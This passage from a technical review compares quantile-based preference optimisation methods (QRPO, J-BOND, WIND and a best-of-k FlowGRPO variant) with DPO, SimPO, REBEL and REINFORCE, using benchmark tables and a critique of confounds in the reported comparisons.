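However, the competing methods all trained for the quality of a single answer, so these comparisons change the goal of training as well as the reward. In the earlier calculation, using e^(10u) instead of the plain quantile raised the best-of-4 win rate by about five points. The gains in the trained models are about the same size, so the choice of function could explain most of them. Quantiles still help because they allow the same function to be used for all prompts and reward models.

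### QRPO against DPO, SimPO and REBEL

Matrenok and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, training 225 models with each of four methods: QRPO, DPO, SimPO and REBEL. They started from Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and used two chat datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried nine pairs of learning rate and β in each of six data settings, which varied the source of the training answers and whether a round of supervised fine-tuning came first. That makes 216 runs per method, and nine more on LeetCode programming problems bring the total to 225.

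They chose each method's best checkpoint by its ArmoRM reward on validation prompts, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an automated judge compares answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the win rates, corrected for length.

| Model and dataset | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
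| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

QRPO has the highest length-corrected win rate on both datasets with Llama. With Mistral, it leads SimPO by only 0.4 points on one dataset and ties with DPO and SimPO on the other. Without the correction, QRPO falls behind DPO on Mistral, with 46.6% against 49.8% on Magpie-Air and 36.7% against 39.0% on UltraFeedback. The uncorrected win rate for Llama on UltraFeedback is 65.6%, far above the corrected 49.8%, which suggests that this model's answers were unusually long.

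With Llama, QRPO led on AlpacaEval even though SimPO's average training reward before length correction was slightly higher on both datasets (0.1976 against 0.1972, and 0.1539 against 0.1504). A higher uncorrected reward therefore doesn't explain QRPO's lead.

REBEL is the most informative baseline because it is also a regression method but keeps the raw reward. QRPO beats it in all four rows, by between 3.7 and 10.3 points. However, REBEL fits pairs of answers and QRPO fits single ones, so any benefit could come from either this difference or the transform. Training QRPO on the same data to fit differences in quantile would show how much the transform contributes by itself.

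The hyperparameter search may also have favoured QRPO. All methods had the same number of runs, but QRPO's three β values for chat (0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003) covered a range that had worked well in preliminary experiments on another chat dataset. REBEL's values (0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01) came from an earlier paper with a similar setup. They were a factor of 100 apart, so the search could easily have missed REBEL's best value.

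The best models did not always use the same data either. For Llama on Magpie-Air, all four had supervised fine-tuning and then trained on the dataset's answers. On UltraFeedback, the best QRPO model was trained the same way, but the other three methods did best with answers generated by the starting model. When all four methods trained on the best and worst of six such answers, with no extra fine-tuning, the average test rewards were 0.154 for SimPO, 0.151 for QRPO and 0.149 for both DPO and REBEL. QRPO still beats REBEL on matched data, but its advantage looks smaller than the ten-point gap on AlpacaEval suggests.

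Each setting had only one training run, so a lead of one or two points could disappear if the runs were repeated. QRPO used only one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air, so its success there can't depend on fine distinctions of rank.

The LeetCode experiment avoids relying on an unreliable reward model because its reward is the share of test cases that a program passes. Training and evaluation use the same measure, but here it is close to what the user wants. The table gives the average pass rate, with the standard deviation over three rounds of sampling from each model.

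| Method | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 20.9 ± 0.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct programs | 18.8 ± 1.1% |
| SimPO | 22.3 ± 1.4% |
| REBEL | 26.1 ± 1.8% |
| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4% |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0% |

QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, about 1.5 times the combined standard deviation. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the lead to QRPO's use of absolute rewards, which DPO reduces to preferences. But DPO also leads REBEL, which keeps the exact difference in pass rate between two programs, and their explanation doesn't account for that. The size of the reward may matter less here than how easily a model trains with each loss.

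### J-BOND and the Gemma models

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on Gemma 7B. They ran REINFORCE on the raw reward with four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher average reward than all four runs at a given divergence from the original model. J-BOND's reward rose steadily during training, while the REINFORCE results depended heavily on the penalty strength.

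The reward model used in training also produced the evaluation scores. That doesn't favour the quantile method here, because the evaluation measured average raw reward. At any divergence, an optimal raw-reward policy would score at least as high as J-BOND, so the REINFORCE runs must have fallen short of their optimum. J-BOND was easier to train in this setup, but the result doesn't show that its answers were better.

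The comparison between J-BOND and REINFORCE also doesn't show that the quantile reward caused the difference in results, because J-BOND's reference policy follows the trained policy, while REINFORCE's stays fixed. The way the reference moves can change the trade-off by itself, as the lower divergence with gradual updates showed. In other runs on Gemma 2B, an extra penalty for moving away from the moving reference also improved the trade-off.

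J-BOND also adds fine-tuning to its policy gradient. Sessa and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together in summarisation runs that aimed at best-of-8. Combining them brought the policy close to the best-of-8 distribution in both directions of the KL divergence, which neither part achieved alone. The fine-tuning part alone also raised the log-quantile more slowly. Running REINFORCE on raw scores, with the same moving reference and fine-tuning term, would separate the effect of the reward from these other features.

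Google DeepMind used J-BOND for several released models besides Gemma 1.1, including RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B and the programming model CodeGemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that Gemma 1.1 7B did better than Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following. The two models had different developers, training data and pretraining, so this comparison is weak evidence about J-BOND's effect. J-BOND's use in these releases shows that a crude rank reward based on two samples is stable enough for production training.

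### Related methods since J-BOND

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) compared WIND, their method for repeating best-of-n distillation, with J-BOND as a baseline. They prove that repeated best-of-n leads to the equilibrium of a game in which each player maximises the logarithm of its win rate against the other. WIND removes the logarithm, which makes the objective easier to estimate from samples. They report that WIND matched or outperformed J-BOND on various benchmarks and was more efficient to train. Both methods depend only on which answer has the higher reward, so the result is evidence about the logarithm and the training procedure, but not about whether ranks are better than raw scores.

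In a more recent study of image generators, *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) changed only one part of FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, to prepare the model for best-of-k sampling. For each image in a group, their method compares the average best score in subsets of size k that include the image with the average best score in subsets that leave it out. It then combines the differences for several values of k into one advantage. This gives high-ranked images more weight but keeps the sizes of the gaps between scores, so the method is similar but not identical to using quantile rewards.

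They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one benchmark of image composition and tested it on GenEval2, a harder one.

| Model | Score with one image | Score with the best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.180 | 0.685 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.219 | 0.647 |
| Modified advantage | 0.229 | 0.700 |

Ordinary FlowGRPO improved single images but made the best of 128 worse than before training. This could not happen to an exactly optimal policy tested on its training prompts and reward, because any increasing reward shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers and so improves the best of N for every N. The guarantee did not apply here because the test prompts were harder than the training prompts and the evaluation used a different scoring method. The same could happen to a distilled language model on unfamiliar prompts, so a team that plans to sample its model repeatedly should measure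 best-of-N performance on prompts outside the training set.
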